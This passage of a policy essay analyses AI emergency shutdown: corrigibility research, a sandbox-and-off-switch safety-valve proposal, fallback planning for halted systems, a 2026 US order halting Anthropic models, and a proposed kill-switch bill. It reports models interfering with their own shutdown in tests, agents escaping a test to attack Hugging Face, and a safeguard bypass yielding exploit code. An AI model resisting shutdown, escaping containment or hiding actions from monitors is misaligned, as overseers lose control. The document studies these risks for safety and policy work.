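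Thorstad is probably right about an agent whose training has mostly succeeded. But an emergency stop also has to work on an agent whose training has failed, and such an agent may not respect people's wishes. He is also arguing against the claim that AI could resist shutdown on the way to an existential catastrophe, and an agent could empty a company's bank account without coming close to that.

### Changing what the agent prefers

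The first theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference between running and stopping. One way to build such an agent is to compensate it for shutdown with the reward it would otherwise have expected. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that this indifference is fragile. The agent lets people switch it off if avoiding the button is slightly worse for the agent than accepting it, but avoids shutdown if it could put the button's computing resources to slightly better use. It also will not necessarily build the same indifference into other agents it creates.

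Building on Thornley's later work, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in simple grid games to have no preference between longer and shorter games. The agents learned this almost perfectly, but Thorstad objects to the resulting loss of performance. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game or ten in a long one. An ordinary agent always chooses the long game and gets ten, while an agent with no preference chooses at random and averages 5.5. A company might accept that loss in an agent that controls dangerous equipment, but would be unlikely to accept it in one that pays invoices.

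Developers could instead give a stop command priority over everything else. According to Perez, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that an ordinary scale of rewards can't express such a rule, because a large enough reward for finishing the task would outweigh any finite penalty for disobedience. The stop command therefore has to rank above every other goal, however large the reward for that goal. Perez notes that even this solution works only if the surrounding infrastructure can bring everything to a safe state.

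In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes making shutdown an AI system's main goal and useful work its second. Developers would put the system in a weak inner sandbox inside a much stronger outer one, with an off switch between the two. The inner sandbox should be weak enough that any ability that worried the developers would let the system escape it and reach the switch. For example, a system that gained unrestricted access to the web could shut itself down by visiting a particular page. A weak system would do its work because it couldn't reach the switch, but a dangerously capable one would switch itself off, as a safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high.

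Conitzer offers an informal proof that this would prevent dangerous systems, on four conditions:

1. For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is already enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test a system between those two levels before they try anything stronger.
3. That system does escape at once and press the switch.
4. The developers then stop building stronger systems.

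He calls these assumptions strong. The third holds only if training can give a system the goal its developers chose, which is much of what is in doubt. The fourth depends on how people behave, which nothing in the design enforces. A company whose best model keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, particularly if stopping work hurts its competitive position, as OpenAI says its own pauses do.

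The proposal also guards only against dangerous ability, not ordinary harm. An invoice agent paying a fraudster would be too weak to reach the switch, so it would keep paying.

### What a rule can rely on

In laboratory tests, some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown. The tests are contrived, and Perez points out that the models often suspect they are being tested and that the results don't show how often models interfere in real use. Thorstad adds that in the most comprehensive study, which covered thirteen models, one model accounted for most of the interference once researchers had told the models to allow shutdown. When a team at Google DeepMind gave three models clearer instructions, the resistance disappeared. This is consistent with recorded incidents, in which resistance is rare.

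But if a model's acceptance depends on how an operator words an instruction, a law can't safely rely on it. The operator might word the instruction badly, or the model might meet an untested situation. Acceptance also comes from the same training that is supposed to make the model behave well, so it is not an independent safeguard in the sense used in the earlier calculation.

Developers still have good reason to work on acceptance, since a model that accepts shutdown will not search for gaps in the other controls. However, a legal duty to be able to shut a system down must depend on controls outside the model. This supports the technical independence Perez wants, but does not by itself justify a separate law.

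## What a fallback plan must contain

Controls outside a model can stop it even if it doesn't comply, but they don't replace the work people relied on it to do. A hospital may use AI to sort incoming patients by urgency, a bank to approve payments, and a water company to schedule its pumps. If one of these systems stops and nothing takes its place, harm can begin within minutes.

Perez imagines an extreme case in which a misaligned agent that allocates a country's electricity diverts power to its own computing and takes down the desalination plants that supply most of the drinking water. Somebody halts the agent, but the plants need days to recover, and people have no other supply until then.

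Without a fallback plan, people are also slower to shut a system down. Staff who know that a shutdown will close the emergency department will want more evidence before ordering it, and the system keeps doing harm while they look.

A usable plan has eight parts: a map of what depends on the system, a safe state for each use, a substitute, notice to users, a way to close unfinished tasks, preserved evidence, rehearsals, and conditions for restart.

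### The map and the safe states

Planning starts with a list of what depends on the system. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Darren Guccione, chief executive of the security company Keeper Security, advises organisations to record which critical processes use AI models, which suppliers provide them, and which data and systems they access. For agents, the list should also include service accounts and digital keys, since the work can't resume without them.

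Mapping what depends on an AI system is hard. An opinion piece in TechRadar, by an executive at a software vendor, describes large organisations that run thousands of models, agents and outside services but know little about the supply chain behind them. For example, a European company may run an application in a Frankfurt data centre that calls a model hosted elsewhere. Without a map, whoever orders a shutdown learns what depended on the system only when those things stop working. Firefighters at Lac-Mégantic similarly learned that the train's air brakes depended on the locomotive's engine only after it had been shut down.

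Managers can also use the map to decide what to restore first. In ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, Todd Thiemann, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, uses the term "minimum viable company" for the services a business must restore before it can operate at all. A bank would probably need to restore the program that approves its payments before an experimental office chatbot.

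Each use on the map needs its own safe state, because one model may do very different jobs. A customer-service chatbot is safe when it is off. A program that controls water pumps may be safer if the pumps hold their last setting until an engineer arrives, since stopping them could cut the pressure across a town. For the hospital, the safe state might be the last list of patients, frozen and handed to a nurse. If nobody has chosen these safe states beforehand, a halt leaves everything as it happened to be at that moment. A process plant avoids that by shutting down in a set order, and some uses of AI will need to do the same.

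### Substitutes

An organisation can replace a halted system with people, an older model or another supplier.

Manual work needs no AI, but it is slow, and people forget how to do jobs they have handed over. An older model is quick to install and its faults are familiar. It suits a halt like the one in June 2026, which covered only Anthropic's two most capable models. But it may share the defect that caused the halt, and it will also be unavailable if the supplier's whole service goes down.

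Switching to another supplier protects customers against a shutdown. Sahil Agarwal, the chief executive of Enkrypt AI, would like customers to be able to switch "in a matter of seconds", according to IT Brew's *What can IT pros do if an AI vendor disappears?*. That is optimistic for most customers today. Johnny Yu of the research firm IDC told ITPro that, as far as he knows, a customer can't simply transfer login credentials or the state of a conversation to another model. Copies of prompts and past outputs make the move easier, but they can't replace the service while it is off.

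Fast switching between models also has a danger that ordinary continuity planning tends to miss. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explains in USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that an agent cut off from every American model could switch to a Chinese one. A hospital would want automatic switching if its supplier had failed, but the same feature lets an agent carry on with a new model after officials have halted it because of what it was doing. The plan must therefore allow staff to switch models when the model is the problem, but require automatic switching to be off before anyone stops the model when the agent is the problem.

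### The backlog

Even if staff keep working by hand while an AI system is shut down, the resulting backlog can take weeks to clear. In a hypothetical office that receives 10,000 cases a day, the AI can handle all of them and staff can handle 2,000 by hand. If someone halts the AI for five days, the backlog grows by 8,000 cases a day and reaches 40,000. When the AI returns, it and the staff together clear 12,000 cases a day, but 10,000 new ones keep arriving, so the backlog shrinks by 2,000 a day and takes 20 days to clear.

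If *a* is the number of cases arriving each day, *m* the number staff can handle by hand, *c* the combined capacity after the restart and *L* the length of the halt in days, the recovery time is:

*L*(*a* − *m*) / (*c* − *a*)

In this office, each day of halt requires four days of recovery. Recovery time depends heavily on the staff, because they reduce the backlog both during the halt and after it. If they could handle 4,000 cases a day, the backlog would be 30,000 and would clear in seven and a half days. If they went back to other duties as soon as the AI returned, *c* would equal *a* and the backlog would never clear.

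The order in which staff handle cases also matters. Suppose one case in ten is urgent. Staff have time for all 1,000 urgent cases that arrive each day, provided they can tell which ones they are. If they take cases in order of arrival, they will spend all five days on the first day's cases, and 4,000 urgent cases will still be waiting when the AI is restored. An office that relies on the AI to sort cases needs another way to identify the urgent ones, perhaps a question on the application form.

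### Several substitutes with one weak point

A customer with three suppliers may be less safe than it thinks, because their outages may be related. If each were unavailable 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons, all three would be unavailable together one-millionth of the time, or about 32 seconds a year. In early September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had overlapping disruptions that lasted around two to three hours, ITPro reports. Even if all three were unusable together for only one hour, that would equal more than a century of simultaneous downtime at the calculated rate.

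The 1% figure is invented, and one morning of failures can't show how often suppliers fail together. But suppliers can fail together in several ways. Two software products with different names may call the same model. Two different models may run in the same company's data centres, or check passwords through the same identity service. When one supplier fails, its customers may all move to the next one and overload it.

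A single government order can also disable both an AI system and its fallback. A British company that replaces one American model with another is still exposed to US government orders, which is part of the concern about dependence on foreign technology in Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*.

IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?* reports that, after the June withdrawal, Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security suggested companies consider a mix of frontier, older and open-weight models, with some on their own premises. An open-weight model on a company's own machines is probably the most independent AI substitute, since no outside supplier can withdraw it. But keeping one ready costs money, and smaller firms are more likely to depend on a single model. Their realistic fallback may be to have people do the work by hand, as with the two clerks and a list that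 were the fallback for the invoice agent.

### Notice, unfinished tasks and evidence

Users need to hear about a halt when it happens. Customers in Britain lost Anthropic's models in June without warning, according to Mondaq. An emergency may leave no time for advance notice, which could also help a criminal who is misusing the system. But a company can write the message beforehand and send it when the halt begins, through a channel that doesn't depend on the halted system.

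If people aren't told that a system has been shut down, they may assume it is running and has nothing to report. A nurse who sees no alerts from a patient monitor may conclude that the patients are fine. Other users will keep resubmitting the same request, leaving the office with duplicates to sort out on top of its backlog.

The next step is to find out what the system had already started. For a payment, Gulf News suggests checking whether it is pending, completed or still possible to stop. Changed customer records need a similar check. Otherwise, staff may see no activity on the dashboard and assume the danger is over while other services are still carrying out the agent's earlier instructions.

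Operators usually need to undo an agent's mistakes without undoing the legitimate work it did in the same period, which Yu describes as the new challenge in recovery. If the invoice agent made 300 payments yesterday and six went to a fraudster, cancelling all of them would leave 294 honest suppliers unpaid. Separating the mistakes from the legitimate work requires a record of each action, what prompted it and who had authorised it.

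Investigators need those records too, along with the model's weights from the time of the failure. Perez warns that cutting the power may destroy or corrupt the logs, so staff should copy them to a safe place first if they can safely wait. The developer can't preserve everything by itself, since the customer may have the only record of what the agent did with its tools. Without both the weights and the records, nobody will have good grounds for saying a repaired system is safe.

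### Rehearsal and restart

Until staff rehearse a fallback plan, its estimate of how much work they can do is a guess. In the invented office, one working day without the AI would show whether staff could handle the planned 2,000 cases a day. If they managed only 800, a five-day halt would leave a backlog of 46,000 cases, which would take about 57 days to clear instead of 20.

Few organisations seem to have rehearsed what they would do after shutting down an AI system. ITPro cites a Kiteworks survey in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, so it benefits from alarming results, and the question was only about stopping an agent. Still, an organisation that has never tested a shutdown is unlikely to have rehearsed the days that follow.

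The plan must also specify when the system may come back and who decides. Unlike an ordinary computer service, an AI system isn't necessarily ready once it runs again, because it may run normally and still be unsafe. Yu points out that the same input doesn't always produce the same output, so he would check a restored system's answers for a while. Thiemann adds that after an attack that planted false data, the most recent backup may also contain that data. He thinks an organisation should be able to prove that the restored version is the right one and safe to run.

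A sensible set of restart conditions would require that:

- investigators have found the cause, or have at least ruled out the causes that would make a restart dangerous
- someone has tested the repair against the original failure
- staff have closed or cancelled the old tasks, so that the agent doesn't resume them
- a named person has approved the restart, after hearing from someone who isn't responsible for the backlog
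- the system returns in stages, with a limit that stops it again if the problem recurs

The fourth condition is there because almost any repair looks good enough when a backlog is growing. The fifth slows recovery. If the invented office ran its AI at half capacity for the first week, AI and staff would handle 7,000 cases a day, and the backlog would grow from 40,000 to 61,000 before it began to shrink. The office would need more than five weeks from the restart to catch up. That delay may be acceptable, but the office's managers should know how long it would be before they promise a cautious return.

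The June episode followed roughly this course, and the government validated Anthropic's repair before access returned. Perez notes that no statute required any of this. The AI Kill Switch Act would not require it either, since it sets no conditions for restarting a system. Perez wants every public order to stop a system to state the conditions for restarting it and who may certify that the operator has met them. Otherwise a company can restart too early, or an official can leave a harmless system switched off because nobody is responsible for ending the halt.

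### What the law requires

Legislators have written fallback duties of very different strength.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15(4) | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | Robustness, for which backup or fail-safe plans are one option | None specified for the plans |
| Montana's bill as introduced | Anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure | A way to return to human control, and a plan for operating without the AI | Tests and a yearly review |
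| Montana's act as passed | The same, but only for "critical" AI | A "reasonable" risk management policy | None |
| The EU's DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Continuity plans, and exit plans for important suppliers | At least yearly for continuity plans |

The wording of Article 15 is weak. As Perez points out, robustness "may" come from redundancy, which "may" include backup or fail-safe plans. A provider could therefore comply without a backup plan if it made the system robust in some other way. The article also concerns the system's resilience to faults. A bank whose loan program has stopped needs a way to assess loans, but the provider could satisfy Article 15 without giving it one.

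Montana came close to a much stronger rule. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable that control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". They would also have had to consider the disruption a shutdown might cause and test a plan for running the facility without AI. These requirements, set out in three short paragraphs, covered the safe state, the substitute and the rehearsal.

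The bill's sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, requested the amendment that removed all of this, according to the Montana Legislature's copy of the amendment, and a Senate committee passed the amended bill in February 2025. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires only a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The deployer writes the policy after starting to use the system, and a plan prepared under federal rules also meets the requirement.

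The act also covers fewer systems than the first draft did. It applies to AI that makes a "consequential decision", a phrase it does not define, or is a substantial factor in one. It excludes systems meant for a "narrow procedural task". A program that adjusts the speed of a pump might fall outside the act. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still lists the law by its old title, as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure", although the final text does not require them.

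DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has applied to financial firms in the EU since January 2025. It isn't specific to AI, but it will usually cover a bank's access to a hosted model as an IT service. The bank must identify which of its processes depend on outside suppliers and test its continuity plans at least once a year. For services that support critical or important functions, it also needs an exit plan that identifies alternatives and explains how it would move to them. Before signing a contract for such a service, it must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it already relies too much on that supplier. Of these rules, this requirement comes closest to addressing the common weak point.

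DORA is an imperfect fit for an emergency halt. It requires contracts for important services to include a transition period in which the old supplier keeps working while the customer moves. A supplier ordered to halt can't do that. A bank could also meet the exit requirement by switching to another AI model, even if it couldn't do the work by hand.

Perez says that no existing continuity law requires institutions to keep essential services going during an AI-related interruption. He cites American continuity rules on health data, the power grid and banking, none of which requires an institution to be able to deliver its service without AI. His claim seems a little too strong for European finance, given DORA, but even DORA does not specifically require institutions to be able to work without AI.

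### When the stop fails

A halt may come too late or reach only part of the system. Perez therefore proposes a second layer of protection, which he compares to adapting to climate change rather than preventing it.

He would require physical equipment under an agent's control to have a clearly marked manual stop that anyone present can use without a password. This would deal with his example of the child and the overheating oven. He accepts that the stop helps only with dangers a person present can interrupt, so it would not stop an agent that is emptying a bank account.

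Hospitals, banks and utilities would have a duty to maintain a minimum level of service, such as enough to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing. Rules for each sector would set that level. The authority that orders shutdowns would also need a plan for working without the systems it might have to stop. An agency that relies on a particular model to help draft its orders and read its incident reports will have difficulty doing that work when it has to halt the model.

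Perez also wants the law to delay when some actions become final. A bank might hold a transfer before settling it, or a company might keep deleted files recoverable for a time. In the earlier example, the invoice agent sent a fraudster $60,000 over five hours. A six-hour hold on payments to new suppliers would have let staff cancel them all. Honest new suppliers would also wait six hours for their money, which seems a minor burden. The wait might matter more for an emergency purchase of medicine, and Perez would make exceptions where delay is dangerous.

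His last measure is to keep essential records where no agent can reach them. Institutions would hold offline copies and practise restoring from them. Individuals would have a right to keep usable copies of their critical medical and financial records in a separate "vault". The measures for institutions are ordinary good practice. The vault is more doubtful, because the copies would go out of date unless people kept renewing them, and a store of everyone's medical records would attract thieves.

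### Shutdown rules or continuity rules?

There is a good case for leaving fallback duties to ordinary continuity law, because a plan that covered only government-ordered halts would miss outages with other causes. In early September 2026 a bloom of cyanobacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity, as Perez mentions in a note to his scenario about a rogue agent, and the same reserves would have helped against either one. AI services also shut down for commercial reasons. Los Angeles's school district launched a chatbot called "Ed" in March 2024, and by July its supplier had furloughed most of its staff and the bot was off, according to IT Brew.

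The duties also fall on different companies. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* (2026), the lawyer Nikki Bhargava says she reads the bill as aimed at developers and the first companies to build systems on their models, with at least $500 million in annual revenue from the technology. The bill has a clause on backup systems, but it would probably put no duties on a hospital that uses the model. The hospital's health regulator already knows the hospital and can judge what counts as minimum service there.

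The case for putting fallback duties with shutdown rules starts with the differences between a halt and an outage. An outage ends when engineers repair the service, but a halt lasts until somebody decides that the system is safe, which could take an afternoon or, as in June, nineteen days. A continuity plan that assumes a three-hour outage will fail well before the end of a halt that long. Under such a plan, staff also restore service as fast as they can, while in a halt they must first preserve evidence and perhaps switch off automatic failover. And an official who is about to order a halt needs to know what depends on the system, which she can't learn from a continuity plan kept in a hospital's files.

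Montana's experience suggests a practical reason to keep shutdown and fallback duties at least partly separate. The bill put the duty to be able to disable the AI in the same section as the duty to be able to work without it, and one amendment removed both. A fallback duty in the rules for water companies would not have been at risk in that vote.

The most sensible way to divide these requirements is by who can meet them. Continuity rules can require the map, the substitutes, the minimum service and the rehearsals, because only the organisation that uses the AI can provide them. Shutdown rules can cover notice from the developer, the preservation of weights and logs, and the conditions for restart. Continuity regulators would then need to add one scenario to the drills they already require, in which the halt has no known end date and nobody may switch the same agent to another model.

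## Who may order a shutdown, on what evidence and with what review

In June 2026 Anthropic's customers faced a halt under a US government order that applied "until further notice". Six days later, four members of Congress were still asking what it would take to lift the order. The episode shows how a government stops an AI model when no statute sets rules for doing so. The AI Kill Switch Act, which one of the four members introduced in July, would supply some of those rules.

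### The June directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They shared one underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, whose help the company might have needed to fix the problem.

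*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents the two sides' incompatible accounts of the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get a working cyberweapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the bypass as little more than asking the model to read some code and repair its flaws. The company said that it had received only verbal evidence, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

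When Anthropic later tested the reported technique on other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also obtained code that exploited one of the vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could produce that code too, including its small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the order removed very little danger, because anyone could get the same help from other models. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the outcome.

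The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, a second letter allowed named organisations to use Mythos 5 and stated that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, Commerce withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained its new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government more access to some models before release, faster warnings about bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) advises scrutinising the terms.

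### Did Commerce have the authority?

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that Lutnick's letter cited two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows Commerce to tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports if they might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries. Lutnick wrote that officials feared the models could reach such services in China, Russia or elsewhere, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). That fear explains a ban on Russian intelligence officers better than it explains a ban that covers all Canadians.

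It is also unclear whether answering a user's prompt counts as an export. Export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But people who use Fable 5 receive only its answers, not its weights or code. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department treated remote access to software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

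Commerce could reply that access does leak the technology, because a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Under export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code (the form a computer runs) doesn't count as an export, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the controlled source code. Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government, that an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon may itself be controlled technology. But the letter restricted the models and didn't mention particular answers, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes. On the published arguments, the critics have the stronger case.

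Anthropic objected but complied, and the lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which had employees in Canada and sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left a court little time to decide. American courts usually decline to rule on an order that has ended, although they make an exception for short-lived orders that the government is likely to repeat against the same party. A government can therefore use a doubtful power for a few weeks and stop before a judge examines it.

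Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had no interagency review and needed none (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", a reference to reports that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Commerce could therefore withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of people on its own, although a licence application to let one foreigner use it would normally also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments.

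On 2 June, ten days before the letter, an executive order had set up a gentler, voluntary scheme under which developers could show new models to officials up to 30 days before release. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, objects that the government disabled Fable 5 within a day of a corporate complaint, even though the model had been through official reviews in both the United States and Britain. After June, developers had reason to regard the scheme as not fully voluntary. On the day of the second letter, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would release GPT-5.6 to vetted partners first. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the two restrictions together. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

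So the government could already stop a model within hours, but without a standard of evidence, a set procedure or a prompt review. Two days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for rules of this kind, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party and for government power to block a model based on the results, with protection against political favouritism.

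### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Ted Lieu, one other Democrat and two Republicans signed the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), addressed to Lutnick. It asks, among other things, what evidence the department had, whether other models could do the same, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and who decides when access returns. Lieu's House bill, H.R. 9917, settles who gives the order and how a company can contest it, but not how strong the evidence must be.

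The bill applies to AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power at cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, makes it available to others, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. It would have to keep the four capabilities described earlier, from stopping inference to full shutdown, and report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. The same kind of incident allows the Secretary of Homeland Security to give an order. It means any of the following, outside structured testing:

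- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

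Only the second trigger requires any harm. Read literally, the fourth could cover many ordinary faults. Suppose the company tells its invoice agent to pay each invoice on the due date, but the agent pays them all early because it has learned to keep its queue short. The agent is pursuing a goal nobody intended, so the Secretary could issue an order if the model running it is large enough. The bill lists examples, such as a system that obtains its own weights or disobeys instructions in a "high-stakes context", but it doesn't define that phrase or limit the trigger to the examples.

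The main restraint is that any order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The Secretary must also consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, a requirement Lutnick did not face, though neither can veto the order. Afterwards the Secretary must report to Congress on the determination behind the order, but there is no deadline.

A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider, and must obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill doesn't specify whether that court may suspend the order while it considers the case, although federal appeals courts generally have that power. The bill gives these rights only to the company and not to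 its customers, although it was a customer who sued in June.

### Whom the penalties would frighten

The bill sets the same maximum penalties for every company: $20 million a day for disobeying an order and $2 million a day for other violations. The smallest company it covers has $500 million in annual revenue from the technology, or about $1.4 million a day, so the penalty for disobeying an order is nearly 15 times its daily revenue. For a company with $7.3 billion in annual revenue, that penalty equals one day's revenue. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would take in about $137 million a day, almost seven times the penalty.

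If an order halted everything that company sold, obeying it for the week of reconsideration would cost $959 million in revenue, while defying it would cost at most $140 million in penalties. A real order would rarely halt everything, and a company saves some money when its servers are idle. The Attorney General could also seek a court order, and judges can punish defiance more severely than the bill does. Still, the fixed penalty deters defiance most among the companies that would lose the least by obeying. A penalty set as a share of revenue would avoid this.

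The Secretary can impose either penalty only after notice and the chance of a hearing. An exemption could matter more than the size of the penalties. If a technical defect causes a violation and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, the bill does not count it as a violation. A company could receive a shutdown order, find that its switch doesn't work, and owe nothing if it repaired the switch three weeks later. This leniency is reasonable for late paperwork, but it leaves companies little financial reason to test a shutdown switch before it is needed.

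### Events the bill might miss

The bill fits the July breach badly, perhaps because its drafters didn't know about the breach. The copy on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

The agents broke out of a test, and the bill excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents reached Hugging Face's live systems, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. The company could answer that "other structured testing" has no such definition and that the agents were still carrying out the test. The exclusion sensibly prevents researchers who deliberately provoke a model into resisting shutdown from triggering a federal emergency. An exclusion limited to tests whose effects stay inside the test environment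 would still protect that research but would not cover the breach. Congress would have to make that change, because the bill requires the Secretary to update the definitions of a covered company and covered technology every year, but not the definition of an incident.

The bill may also exempt models that a company never offers to others, though this is less certain. It covers a company that makes "such technology" available and earns $500 million from it. If "such technology" means one particular model, unreleased models are exempt. But newly released models would be exempt too, because a model like Fable 5 could not have earned anything in 2025. A court would probably avoid that result by reading the phrase to cover the company's large models in general. OpenAI would then have to be able to shut down its unreleased models too, because it sells others. A laboratory that trained a very powerful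 model and sold nothing would still be exempt, unless the Secretary changed the definition.

The third difficulty is timing, since the Secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred". Supporters describe a broader power. In the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation says that the government could act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill uses similar words only for the graduated measures that companies may have to be able to carry out, not for orders. This may matter little for a rogue system, because concealment or sabotage counts as an incident before it hurts anyone, but it matters a great deal for misuse. In June, the bypass had been demonstrated, but there had been no deaths or known damage, and the model had done what its users asked. Amazon's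 work might also count as red-teaming. The bill would probably not have authorised the order that its sponsors cite as a reason for passing it, and Commerce would have had to turn to export law again.

### The other proposals

Lieu's bill is one of several, and they differ most on who would decide.

| Proposal | Who would decide on a halt | What the halt would reach | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after an incident | Costly models from companies with large AI revenue | In committee in late November; lapses if not passed by 3 January 2027 |
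| AI Emergency Button Act (Senator John Kennedy) | The developer | Advanced models sold in the United States | Fast-track attempt failed on 16 September |
| Sanders–Casar bill | A new federal department | Systems the department finds dangerous | Announced on 23 September |
| California's executive order of 18 September | Nobody yet; it asked experts for recommendations | Emergency shutoffs and independent checks, as subjects for study | Followed by the November plan |
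| California's plan of 18 November | The developer first, then the state if the developer refuses | Training runs, agents and access to models | Needs legislation |
| British amendment to the cyber security bill | The government | Data centres in Britain | Rejected by the government |

Kennedy's bill would require companies to be able to shut down their models, but it would not give any public body the power to order a shutdown. He told the Senate that any advanced model sold in the country "has got to have a kill switch", and that the company would decide when to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He asked for unanimous consent, so one objection was enough to block the bill. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions.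 Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, and Kennedy answered that another study would only cause delay.

Paul's question about scope is fair, and thresholds like those in Lieu's bill would resolve much of it. A prescription program costs far less than $100 million to train, unless it runs on someone else's large model, in which case that model's developer could keep the shutdown switch. Kennedy's bill avoids the risk of an official misusing the power, but it does nothing about a company that refuses to act. California's plan covers that case by giving the company the first chance to act and leaving the state to use its power only if the company won't. The order matters because the company can usually move faster.

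### How much evidence is enough

Lieu's bill requires the Secretary to "determine" that an incident has occurred, and sets no standard of proof. Some simple arithmetic suggests what a standard should depend on. Suppose an official believes with probability *p* that a system is dangerous. Halting it prevents harm worth *H* if she is right, and costs *C* if she is wrong. On average, the halt does more good than harm if:

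*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If the halt would prevent $900 million in harm and a mistaken halt would cost $100 million, she should act once she is more than 10% sure. A partial measure, such as disabling one capability, might prevent only half the harm but cost just $5 million if it proved unnecessary, so it is worth taking once she is a little over 1% sure. The full halt is the better choice only above about 17%, where the extra harm it can be expected to prevent outweighs the extra expected cost of a mistake.

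The evidence required should therefore depend on the scope and length of the order. A suspicion might justify blocking one function for a day, while a worldwide shutdown should require much stronger evidence. A 48-hour halt is less disruptive than a three-week one, so a law could allow the first order on weak evidence and require better evidence for each renewal. Lieu's bill sets no expiry date for orders, so the Secretary would never have to produce better evidence to keep one in force.

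Anthropic's objection in June, that withdrawing one model prevents very little if others offer criminals the same help, also fits the formula. With *H* at $10 million and *C* at $100 million, the official would need to be 91% sure. Nobody knows these amounts in an emergency, and an official who wants to act can always imagine a larger *H*, so someone independent should at least check the reasoning afterwards.

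Anthropic has proposed a way to measure one kind of evidence. Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale for the severity of a bypass, with four criteria:

- how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do
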